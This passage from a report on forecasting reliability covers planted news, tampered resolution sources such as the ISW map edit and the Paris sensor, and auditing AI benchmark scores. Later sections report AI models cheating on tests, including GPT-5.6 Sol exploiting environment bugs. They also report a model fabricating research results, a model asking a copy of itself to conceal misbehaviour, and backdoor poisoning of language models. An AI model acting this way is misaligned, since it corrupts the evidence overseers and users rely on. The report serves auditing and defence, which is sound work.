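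Zhang and Stadie also combined the two defenses by running the passage filter inside each of the eight parts. With four invented articles, 11% of opposing forecasts reversed, and with four altered genuine articles, 7% did. Rerunning the undefended system reversed 9%, so neither attack had a measurable effect. With 16 altered articles, the rate rose to 18%. Zhang and Stadie counted the defense as defeated under a rule set in advance, but this result comes from only 42 questions and could be chance.

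Each forecast then takes 48 calls to a model (40 to check passages and 8 to forecast) instead of one. The combination discarded 39% of genuine passages and changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack. It also raised the share of forecasts too small to act on from 62% to 76%. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a few important forecasts, but probably not for a system that has to react quickly to news.

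### What an operator can do now

The most useful change is for the program to cap each source's likelihood ratio at 1 divided by its control probability, after the model has answered. Suppose the system forecasts a 10% chance of an investigation without an article and 90% with it. If the article has a 20% control probability, the article can multiply the odds by at most 5, so the program should report no more than 36%. Neither study tested this rule. The cap will make the system slow to accept a true story that only one outlet has reported, and the operator still has to estimate the control probability.

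An operator can add the other steps one at a time:

1. Save every passage that contributed to a forecast, with its address and the time the system retrieved it.
2. Group passages that appear to share an origin, then run the forecast again without each group. Use the average of several runs, since a single run can change by chance. If the forecast depends on one group, apply the limit above or send it to a person.
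3. Check the central claim with whoever would have to know about it. The Federal Trade Commission would normally announce a $2.5 billion fine, so the program can search its website before using the Disney story. Silence is weaker evidence when an announcement might be delayed.
4. Accept a publisher's name only if the domain or signature confirms it, and give press releases and pages that anyone can edit a higher control probability.
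5. Compare the forecast with a prediction-market price from before the article appeared, because later prices may reflect the same false story. The company Cassi has a model review any forecast that differs greatly from the market price, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, according to Bastani and colleagues. A large difference should prompt a check, not an automatic correction, since the article may be true.
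6. If the decision can wait a day, run the forecast again then. Other reporters may have confirmed the story, or the company may have denied it.
7. Test the system on a private copy of its archive. Add fabricated articles for both sides of each question, and compare the results with neutral articles and with repeated runs that have no added article. Measure how often the system finds the articles as well as how often its forecasts change, and test each defence on genuine news too.

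Forecasting systems from different companies may find the same false article, just as chatbots do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which AI traders read the same misleading commentary. When all the traders whose type could vary were AI agents, average pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline. An operator who combines several forecasters should therefore ask each company which articles its system used.

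## Choosing and guarding the source that settles a forecast

A forecaster who keeps every fabricated article out of a forecast can still get a bad score if the resolution source gives the wrong answer. On a prediction market, a wrong answer pays the wrong people and enters the record that researchers use to score forecasters and to test AI systems on past questions. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, took each market's outcome from Polymarket's own data. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that the recorded outcome can differ from what happened.

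A forecaster who gives 3% to an event that doesn't happen should get a Brier score of 0.0009 on that question. If the source wrongly reports that the event happened, the score is 0.94. One such error in 100 questions raises the forecaster's average score by about 0.009, nearly as much as Cassi gained by reviewing forecasts that differed from market prices. The same error raises the score of someone who said 40% only from 0.16 to 0.36, so it also makes the worse forecaster look better by comparison.

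Forecasters who expect errors in the source that settles a question will adjust their forecasts to account for them. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, and the source has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting "yes" when it doesn't happen, the forecast with the best expected score is about 7% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05). Anyone who reads that as the chance of the event will overestimate it by more than a factor of three.

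### The Myrnohrad map

Polymarket's users could bet on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 11:59 p.m. New York time on 15 November 2025. The contract, which the data site Struct reproduces, relied on an interactive map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. "Yes" would win if the map showed any part of the junction in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost it.

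Someone at ISW then edited the map to show a Russian advance over the junction. The market resolved to "Yes", and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports returns of up to 33,000% for the winners, so some of them must have bought "Yes" when its price implied a chance of about 0.3%.

Accounts differ on when the edit appeared. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. in New York) on 15 November. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) dates the edit to "the night of November 15-16 EST". The time matters because an edit made after midnight should not have counted. A timestamped copy of the map in an independent archive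 could have settled when the edit appeared.

In its statement of 17 November, ISW called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved", said staff had removed it before work began on the 16th, and apologised. ISW now puts a note on the map while staff are changing it and another when the day's version is final. It also told 404 Media that it objects to the use of its maps for betting.

Other evidence fits ISW's account. In its written assessment for 16 November, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described Russian forces as trying to finish encircling the Ukrainians in Myrnohrad and neighbouring Pokrovsk. Pohorilov (2025) reports in *Russians advance in Myrnohrad and near Huliaipole* that another mapping group, DeepState, was still recording Russian advances in the town six weeks later. Neither source shows who held the junction on the night in question, so ISW's disavowal is the best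 evidence that the advance was false.

The motive for the edit is not established. ISW's statement gives none and doesn't mention betting. Responsible Statecraft reports that ISW took a researcher's name off its website on 18 November, and that one unnamed source said ISW had fired him. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) repeats the claim that he was fired without mentioning that it came from a single source. Even if ISW fired him for the edit, that wouldn't show that he had bet or taken money from someone who had. The large profits don't show it either, because anyone watching the map could have bought "Yes" when the junction turned red.

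The contract already had two safeguards. It allowed DeepState's map to be used, but only if ISW's was unavailable, which doesn't help when ISW's map is available but wrong. It also excluded "temporary glitches or errors", but didn't specify who would identify an error or how long they would wait for one to be found. ISW disowned the edit only after Polymarket had paid the winners.

### The Paris temperature sensor

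Polymarket's contracts on the daily high in Paris used one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026 the temperature there reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. That evening it jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. It peaked at 9:30 p.m. and was back at about 16 °C half an hour later, according to Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays the New York Times. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April.

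The table compares four possible explanations. Its entries are rough judgments of how well each explanation predicts what people observed.

| Observation | Weather | Faulty thermometer | Engine exhaust | Someone heating the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Sudden fall in humidity | Possible | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
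| No jump at nearby stations | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Well-timed bets | Coincidence | Coincidence | Coincidence | Expected |

The rapid temperature jumps are suspicious mainly because of the time of day and the quick return to normal. A front or a hot gust can warm the air quickly, but Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that two meteorologists told the French broadcaster BFMTV these jumps were hard to explain by natural causes.

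**Humidity** helps rule out a faulty thermometer. Warming air by 5 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, for example from 60% to about 44%, whereas a thermometer fault would probably not have changed the humidity reading. The drop in humidity suggests that the air around the sensor really was hot, but it doesn't show what heated it.

None of the nearby stations recorded the jump, which is the strongest evidence against a natural cause. A mass of warm air would have affected more than one station, while an aircraft or a vehicle beside the sensor would not have.

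Only the betting evidence favours deliberate heating over a stray engine. Bets on the two days came to about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for April. Volume alone is weak evidence, since traders also rush in after a surprising reading. The timing of individual bets is more informative. Bubblemaps, a company that analyses blockchain records, found a trader who had bought shortly before the second jump and made 180 times the stake. Some long shots win by luck, but two such wins in nine days, both after a jump at the same station, are much harder to explain that way.

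Outsiders noticed the jumps first. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a group of weather enthusiasts, flagged both. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, had set his phone to alert him to extreme changes because his company certifies insurance that pays out based on the station's readings. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and complained to the airport police.

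The sensor stood behind a one-metre fence beside a public road, and no camera monitored it, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but it didn't reverse the payouts and still relied on a single station.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national office against cybercrime. In July, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still said only that sensors "may have been hacked" in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). Polymarket said the same month that it was in dialogue with the prosecutor's unit, but neither statement names a suspect or a cause.

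### Threats against a reporter

When a contract depends on news reports, bettors can pressure the reporter instead of tampering with an instrument. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel covered it in a short post, unaware that people had bet over $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract didn't count missiles that Israel had intercepted, even if the debris caused damage, so people who had bet "No" needed the object to be a fragment of an intercepted missile and not a warhead.

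Fabian (2026) reports in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that strangers emailed him afterward asking for a correction. Someone circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A bettor offered another journalist part of his winnings to get the report changed. Then a man who said he stood to lose $900,000 described Fabian's family and gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

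Fabian refused to change his report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The case became public because he refused. A reporter who took the money would have kept quiet, so nobody knows how often such offers work.

### Settlement by token holders

Polymarket uses a service called UMA to settle markets based on evidence. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of 2 hours to 2 days, the outcome is final, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer over 48 to 96 hours. They vote secretly, reveal their votes later, and lose part of their stake if their vote is judged incorrect.

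The token holders' vote defines the correct answer, so voters in the minority are penalised. This works when the truth is obvious, because each voter expects the others to choose it. If voters expect a few large holders to back a false answer, they have an incentive to back it too, to avoid the penalty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and thirteen held over 65%, enough to pass a decision. The designers intended that buying that many tokens would cost more than an attacker could gain, but these holders already own them.

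Many people who vote on Polymarket disputes also bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that found at least one voter with a direct stake in about one in five disputes. Barron's (2026) found voters with active bets in 36 of 50 randomly chosen disputes (72%). The difference is too large to be sampling error, so the two newspapers probably linked wallets to bettors differently or covered different periods.

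In every case Barron's found, the vote matched the bet. Someone who believes the answer is "yes" will naturally bet on it and vote for it, so the match doesn't prove dishonesty. But it does mean the vote is not an independent check on what traders believe. UMA's founder told Barron's that the conflicts of interest were too small to matter, and Polymarket pointed to the penalties for voting against "a verifiable outcome". Those penalties are least useful in the cases that go to a vote, because those cases are often the hardest to verify.

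A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Those contracts tend to be large. Bloomberg counted 230 of them in April 2026, with over $1 billion in total trading, or more than $4 million each on average. That is about forty times the average for all Polymarket contracts in Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026).

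*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* proposes having language models read the rules and settle routine disputes, leaving ambiguous ones to people. But a model that settles questions by searching the news may find the same planted article that misled the forecasters.

### Three stations and a median

Using several sources helps only if the settlement rule combines them well. Suppose a contract names three stations around Paris, each run by a different organisation. The readings below are invented.

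| | Station A | Station B | Station C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 18.8 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Someone heats A | 22.0 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Someone heats A and B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |

One false reading moves the mean by a full degree, and a hotter one would move it further. The median rises by only 0.2 °C and can't go above the higher of the two honest readings, however high station A's reading is. With two false readings, the attacker controls the median, which is then worse than the mean. Even the 0.2 °C rise from one false reading could decide a contract on whether the temperature reaches 19 °C.

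If each of the three stations independently has a 5% chance of giving a false report, at least two will do so 0.7% of the time. A 1% chance that one person can falsify all three, perhaps by altering a shared database, raises the total to 1.7%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the database.

A yes-or-no question can use a majority vote of the sources in place of a median. If the Myrnohrad contract had required two of three maps to agree, ISW's edit would have counted only if another map had also shown the junction in red. But map makers often rely on the same videos and official claims, so they can make the same mistake.

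### A procedure for question writers

Before choosing a source, question writers can reduce the reward for tampering by asking about longer periods. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked at 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen and found that a winning $1,000 bet earned $9,000 on average if the contract named a single day, but $1,325 if it covered more than a week. Asking about a whole town over a month, instead of one junction by a particular night, would also make a single edit less likely to change the answer, though the forecast would be less precise.

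1. **Name at least three sources with different owners.** Find out who can edit each one, who can reach its instruments, and when its figures become final. Specify the final version, such as the ISW map with its "finalized" note. Several sources make the rule longer, and honest ones will sometimes disagree because they measure slightly different things.

2. **State how to combine them.** Use a median for numbers and a majority for yes-or-no answers, and specify what happens if one source is missing. Settlement then has to wait for the slowest source. Meduza (2025), for example, publishes a careful map of the war in Ukraine, but its data are typically at least 48 hours old.

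3. **Average over time where one brief reading could decide the question.** Adding 5 °C for 12 minutes raises a one-hour average by 1 °C and a 24-hour average by 0.04 °C. Averaging also makes it more expensive to manipulate a real price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes traders who held very short contracts on an asset's price and then traded the asset itself near settlement to move it. Several accurate price feeds would all have shown the manipulated price. An average takes longer to produce, though, and the highest hourly average won't match the daily high in a weather report.

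4. **Wait before settling.** ISW disowned the Myrnohrad edit within two days, so a three-day delay would have been enough. In Paris, enthusiasts flagged the jump on the first evening, but the official inquiry took weeks. A short delay is therefore best combined with a rule that extends it when someone documents a problem. Delay ties up traders' money and gives people like Fabian's harassers more time, so no single reporter's account should be decisive.

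5. **Save copies.** Archive every source at the deadline and at settlement, preferably with an independent archive. Save the rules too, so that everyone can see later changes. This is cheap and causes no delay, although some interactive maps are hard to archive.

6. **Write the anomaly rule in advance.** A rule for Paris could ignore an hour's readings from any station that rises more than 3 °C in 15 minutes while neither of the others rises by 1 °C. The writer should test these limits on several years of past data, because too strict a rule would discard real weather. The contract should then settle from the remaining stations and not be cancelled. Otherwise a bettor who is about to lose could heat a sensor to get a refund.

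The wording should also distinguish the date of an event from the date it is confirmed. During a 2026 dispute over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin, Polymarket added a note saying that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Even a sensible clarification looks like favouritism when traders already know which side it helps. Vague wording can also delay payouts. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that payouts on a $115 million contract were on hold for days while traders argued about when Iran's supreme leader had ceased to hold office.

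7. **Provide a way to correct scores.** Payments are hard to recover, but a forecasting site can recalculate a Brier score at any time. It should store every forecast and keep the settled outcome separate from its best judgment of what happened, with the evidence and date of each change. If nobody can establish the answer, it should leave the question out of everyone's average. Rankings will then change after people have seen them, which is confusing but better than preserving a known mistake.

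Somebody other than the bettors should decide on corrections and publish the reasons. In June 2024 UMA's voters ruled that Donald Trump's son Barron had not been involved in launching a digital token. Polymarket overruled them and planned to refund people who had bet that he was involved, according to *Polymarket Says It's 'Conclusive' Barron Trump Was Involved in $DJT* (2024). It gave no evidence when it announced this, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the voters' ruling had been wrong.

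## Checking the evidence behind AI evaluations

Published benchmark scores settle many forecasting questions about AI, such as whether any model will reach 90% on a certain mathematics test by December. Forecasters therefore need to know how far to trust a score. A score has six parts, and forecasters can ask who produced each part and who could have changed it.

| Part | Who usually produces it | Who else could change the result |
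|---|---|---|
| Questions | The benchmark's authors | A developer who trains on them |
| Answer key | The benchmark's authors | Anyone who can edit the files |
| Run | The developer or an outside tester | The model, if it can look up answers |
| Grading | A program, a language model or a person | The model, if it can reach the grading program |
| Selection of results | The developer or a leaderboard | Voters, on leaderboards that rank by votes |
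| Report | The developer, a tester or a journalist | Anyone with the right to approve the text |

### Errors in questions and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI models can fix software. Its 500 tasks come from real fixes to public programs. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its new code passes a set of hidden tests, most of which the original programmers wrote for their own use.

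OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests also checked two others that the programmer had repaired at the same time.

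If nobody could fairly pass those 82 tasks, a perfect model would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to tell good models apart.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the test's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

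The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The engineers judged the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks to be tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. That leaves at least about 36 passes on tasks with a different main fault, such as a test that demanded an unstated detail. A model could have guessed the detail from nearby code, remembered it from training or looked it up.

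Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, nearly all unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives a final count, after the June update, of 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

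As far as anyone knows, all these faults are honest mistakes, but an audit would find a planted wrong answer in the same way. Auditors can look for tampering by checking whether the errors helped a particular developer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections while the rankings stayed similar, so the errors probably hadn't favoured any developer much.

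A small audit is often enough to find errors in a benchmark that has many of them. If 42% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of five problems has a 93% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If 10% are wrong, it takes a sample of about thirty to raise that chance to 96%. The checker also has to recognise the error, which can be slow, since a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve.

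### Benchmark contamination

A correct answer key doesn't help if the model has already trained on it. Benchmark authors try to prevent this by putting a *marker string*, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then exclude any page containing the string from their training data. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string, and a model that succeeds has probably trained on a page containing it. But people copy questions without copying the string, so a model that can't complete it may still have trained on the questions.

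OpenAI tested directly for memorised answers by giving GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and having it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce specific details of some repairs. Gemini gave the exact line numbers of a change from only the task's identification number. OpenAI used a second model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers.

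This shows that all three models had seen at least some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this applies to or how many points it added to their scores. A model may also remember an answer that it could have worked out anyway.

Faulty test questions can help show whether a model has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test. One task needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter from a later version of the software. A correct answer to a question that can't be answered from the information given suggests earlier exposure to the solution, just as a mistake shared by two websites suggests a common source.

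A more general method compares a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones that appeared after its training ended. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 old questions and 65% on 200 new ones. The new questions may be harder, so the tester also needs a model whose training ended before either set appeared. If that model gets 50% on the old questions and 42% on the new ones, difficulty explains about 8 of the 15 points and contamination may explain the other 7. But with only 200 questions in each set, the margin of error on those 7 points is about plus or minus 13, so they could be due to chance. The comparison also assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

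Private questions protect better, but they don't stay completely private. Testing a model on the developer's servers means sending the questions there, so the tester must trust the developer not to keep them. New questions also offer less protection as they age. When OpenAI tried its memory probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a whole repair word for word.

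### Rerunning the test

In September 2024 the start-up HyperWrite announced Reflection 70B, a free model whose test scores seemed to beat those of its rivals. Outside testers who ran the published model couldn't reproduce the scores. The developers blamed a faulty upload, which left the testers unsure whether they had the model that had earned the scores. To rerun a test usefully, testers therefore need the exact version of the model, the settings and the program that ran the test.

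The version of a model that was evaluated can differ from the public version with the same name. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. LMArena's September 2025 policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

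A rerun can also change the conditions to test where a score comes from. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 Max had passed tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that the model had found the fix in the project's history or on the web in 63% of its successes. Cursor then blocked both routes, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

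If the 63% applies to the 87.1% score, about 55 points of that score came from tasks where the model looked up the answer, but the score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't. It could apparently have done most of those tasks anyway. A checker who had read the transcripts and discounted every success that involved a lookup would have reported about 32%, far below what the model could do unaided. Cursor sells a competing model, but says that model's score fell by a similar amount. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

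### How to score a model that cheats

The nonprofit METR tests how long a task AI models can complete, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results (METR, 2026).

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
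|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR counted it as cheating when Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task didn't allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

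None of the three rules is neutral. Suppose a model passes 60 tasks out of 100 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 20. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester leaves those tasks out and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out can inflate the score, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. In Sol's case, leaving them out also gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

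The 11.3 hours could also be too high, because METR can mark down only the cheating it detects. A results file would have shown each cheating run as a pass, so somebody has to read the transcripts, which record the model's every step. OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If there isn't time to read everything, the tester should start with passes on the hardest tasks.

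METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly because of scores that OpenAI shared with it. Those scores are useful, but they come from the company whose model METR was testing.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says they checked it for confidential information and that their review changed none of its conclusions. METR also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, but Epoch says it kept editorial control. Readers need to know both who paid for an evaluation and who could change the text.

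Graders can disagree even when nobody cheats. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which paid experts graded AI-written proofs. Some proofs fell on the border between minor and serious flaws, so the best system scored "six or seven" out of 10. A published range like this is more informative than a single number because readers can see the disagreement.

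### Agents that report work they didn't do

AI agents now run experiments and write up the results, so an agent can itself be the source of fabricated evidence. OpenAI acknowledges cases of GPT-5.6 "fabricating research results", according to its documentation for the model, quoted by R&D World. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A second agent therefore may not be an independent check on the first.

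Suppose an agent says that it ran 100 experiments and gives the average result. The evaluator can check this in four steps:

1. Look for a log of each experiment in a place where the agent can't write or delete anything. If the agent wrote the log, it is only another part of the agent's report.
2. Recalculate the average from the logged results.
3. Choose some of the experiments at random, after the agent has finished, and run them again on a clean machine.
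4. Include a few jobs that can't succeed, such as one whose data file is missing, and see whether the agent admits it.

The third step can require many reruns. If the agent invented 5 of the 100 results, rerunning 20 experiments gives a 68% chance of including at least one invented result, and reaching 95% takes 45 reruns. The first step takes less work because a program can check for all 100 logs. But an agent can also run an experiment and misreport what it found, which the second step is better at catching.

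An evaluation that finds no misbehaviour becomes less reassuring as models get better at hiding it. METR was fairly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

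### Publishing the best of many scores

Users of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena calculates a score for each model from millions of these votes. A difference of 100 points means the higher-scoring model should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of 27 is probably too high, even if every user voted honestly.

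The table gives the expected size of this effect if all the versions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Identical versions tested | Points gained if each score has a margin of ±10 | Points gained with a margin of ±21 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 27 | 10 | 21 |
| 50 | 11 | 24 |

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. It is right that a 17-point gap is ordinary luck, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck.

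The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while its text gives 50 points from 20. Arena says the effect is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes come in. It also objects that the simulation behind the 100-point figure used an arbitrary spread of scores. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, makes the same objection and reports that simulated tests of identical versions differed very little.

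Arena's figure of 11 points fits the first column of the table, so it is plausible for identical versions with plenty of votes. Real versions differ, which makes the gain larger. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena argues that choosing the better version is a real improvement. That is partly true, but the winning version may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters, as Llama 4 Maverick seems to have been.

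Private tests also give companies more of the voters' prompts, which they can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained with more Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5%, but gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that the related test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to its own leaderboard.

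Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several Cohere employees helped write the paper, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, while Arena was defending its own product. Arena says that any developer may test versions privately. It also promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores, which would show how often a company's attempts had failed. A forecaster can ask a company how many versions it tested and wait for votes cast after the release.

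### Manipulated votes

Votes can also be dishonest. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that people can tell which model wrote an anonymous answer with over 95% accuracy for most models, which lets them vote for a favourite. In simulations based on past votes, raising the fifth-ranked model to first took about 3,100 dishonest votes. Because that model seldom came up, the attacker would have had to send about 206,000 prompts. Smaller changes took far fewer votes, and 163 were enough to push the fourth-ranked model down one place.

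*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* concludes from simulations using 1.7 million past votes that a few hundred rigged votes can improve a model's rank. The simulations don't include all the site's defences. Chatbot Arena already limited how fast people could vote and screened out bots, and it was adding logins. In early 2025, its operators knew of no real attempts to rig the rankings, but successful manipulation would be hard to notice.

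Rankings can be fragile even when nobody attacks them. The Decoder reports research in which removing 0.003% of users' ratings changed the top-ranked model. The removed ratings were presumably the most influential, so random errors would have less effect. Forecasters should still treat models with nearly equal scores as tied, and question writers should avoid asking which model will rank first on a particular day.

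### Poisoned training data

Someone can also tamper with the model itself by putting harmful documents on websites that developers use for training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, an enormous amount of text for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to give the models a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase.

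Installing the backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. It worked in all the models with 250 documents and in none with 100. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of its training data, about one six-hundredth of the share that researchers had assumed an attack would need.

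Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The model behaved normally without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase, and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the backdoor. A good score is no evidence about poisoning if poisoned and clean models are equally likely to get it.

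The experiments don't show that 250 documents would sabotage a commercial chatbot. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and more complicated behaviours might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows the first stage of training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

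Hashes can't detect text that was harmful from the start, so an evaluator can ask the developer where its training data came from, who could have added to it, and how the developer screened the documents. Researchers are also working on ways to search a finished model for backdoors. If a search finds nothing, the evaluator still needs to know how often the method finds backdoors that researchers have planted.

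### A worked audit of one score

In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The table follows that score through its six parts.

| Part | What Epoch discloses | What a forecaster should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mathematicians wrote them, and 41 of the 43 are private | Did Anthropic keep any questions from earlier tests? |
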